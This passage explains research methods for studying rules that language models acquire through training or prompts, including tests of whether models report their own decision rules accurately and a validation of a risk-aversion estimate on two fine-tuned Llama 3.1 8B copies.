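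Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a sign of accurate reporting inside the models by measuring which of the changes made in training mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap was larger in models that reported accurately (an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08), as would be expected if accurate reports draw on the same internal information as the choices. However, all the accurate reporters were built from the later version of the model and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier version, so the measure may partly reflect how long the underlying model had been trained.

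These results don't carry over directly to rules in a prompt. A prompted rule works only while it is in the prompt, as Buchanan and Foster note. Researchers can remove it, reword it or replace it with a wrong one in the next request, and a model can fail by misreading it. A rule installed by training on examples has no text to misread, and removing it requires going back to the earlier model. If a model follows a rule after training but not when the same rule is in the prompt, it is capable of the behavior but fails in how it uses the prompt. A clearer prompt still might not be enough, because training may have built a skill the original model lacked.

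### Using a known rule to check the measurement

Installed rules are also useful for checking whether a measuring method works. Buchanan and Foster wanted to measure how strongly models avoid risk. They assume that a portfolio's value to a model is

*V* = *μ* − *β*(*σ*<sup>2</sup> + *μ*<sup>2</sup>),

where *μ* is the expected return in percent, *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies, and *β* is the aversion to risk. They estimate *β* from the model's choices or from its internal scores for the two labels.

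The method was tested on two copies of Llama 3.1 8B trained to have known values of *β*, 0.0001 and 0.0045. One choice that distinguishes them is between a portfolio with a return of 14% and a standard deviation of 50 and a safer one with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30. The riskier portfolio has the higher value when *β* = 0.0001 (13.7 against 9.9), but the safer one does when *β* = 0.0045 (5.5 against 1.9).

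On choices that weren't in the training data, the method gave estimates of 0.000087, 13% below the first target, and 0.004560, 1.3% above the second. These errors are small next to the difference between the two copies, but they are about 4.3 and 3.5 times the reported standard errors, so the method didn't recover the targets exactly. The experiment can't show whether the training slightly missed the targets or the method is slightly biased.

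The training also used the formula that the method assumes, so the result shows only that the method can recover *β* when a model's choices fit that formula. If a model instead always chose the portfolio with the highest return among those with a standard deviation below 30, the method would still produce a value of *β*, and researchers would have to notice from the poor fit that the number was misleading. Training a third copy on a rule like that would test whether they could detect the problem.

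Tests of supplied procedures need a similar check, which doesn't require training a model. Researchers can write short programs that answer the 100 loan applications in known ways: one follows the bank's rule but errs on 5% of applications, one uses only the missed-payment habit, one switches between the rule and the habit, and one counts rent as a debt. They then analyze the programs' answers the same way they would analyze a model's. If the analysis classifies the rent-counting program as using the habit, the set of applications needs more cases like the applicant with high rent and no missed payment.
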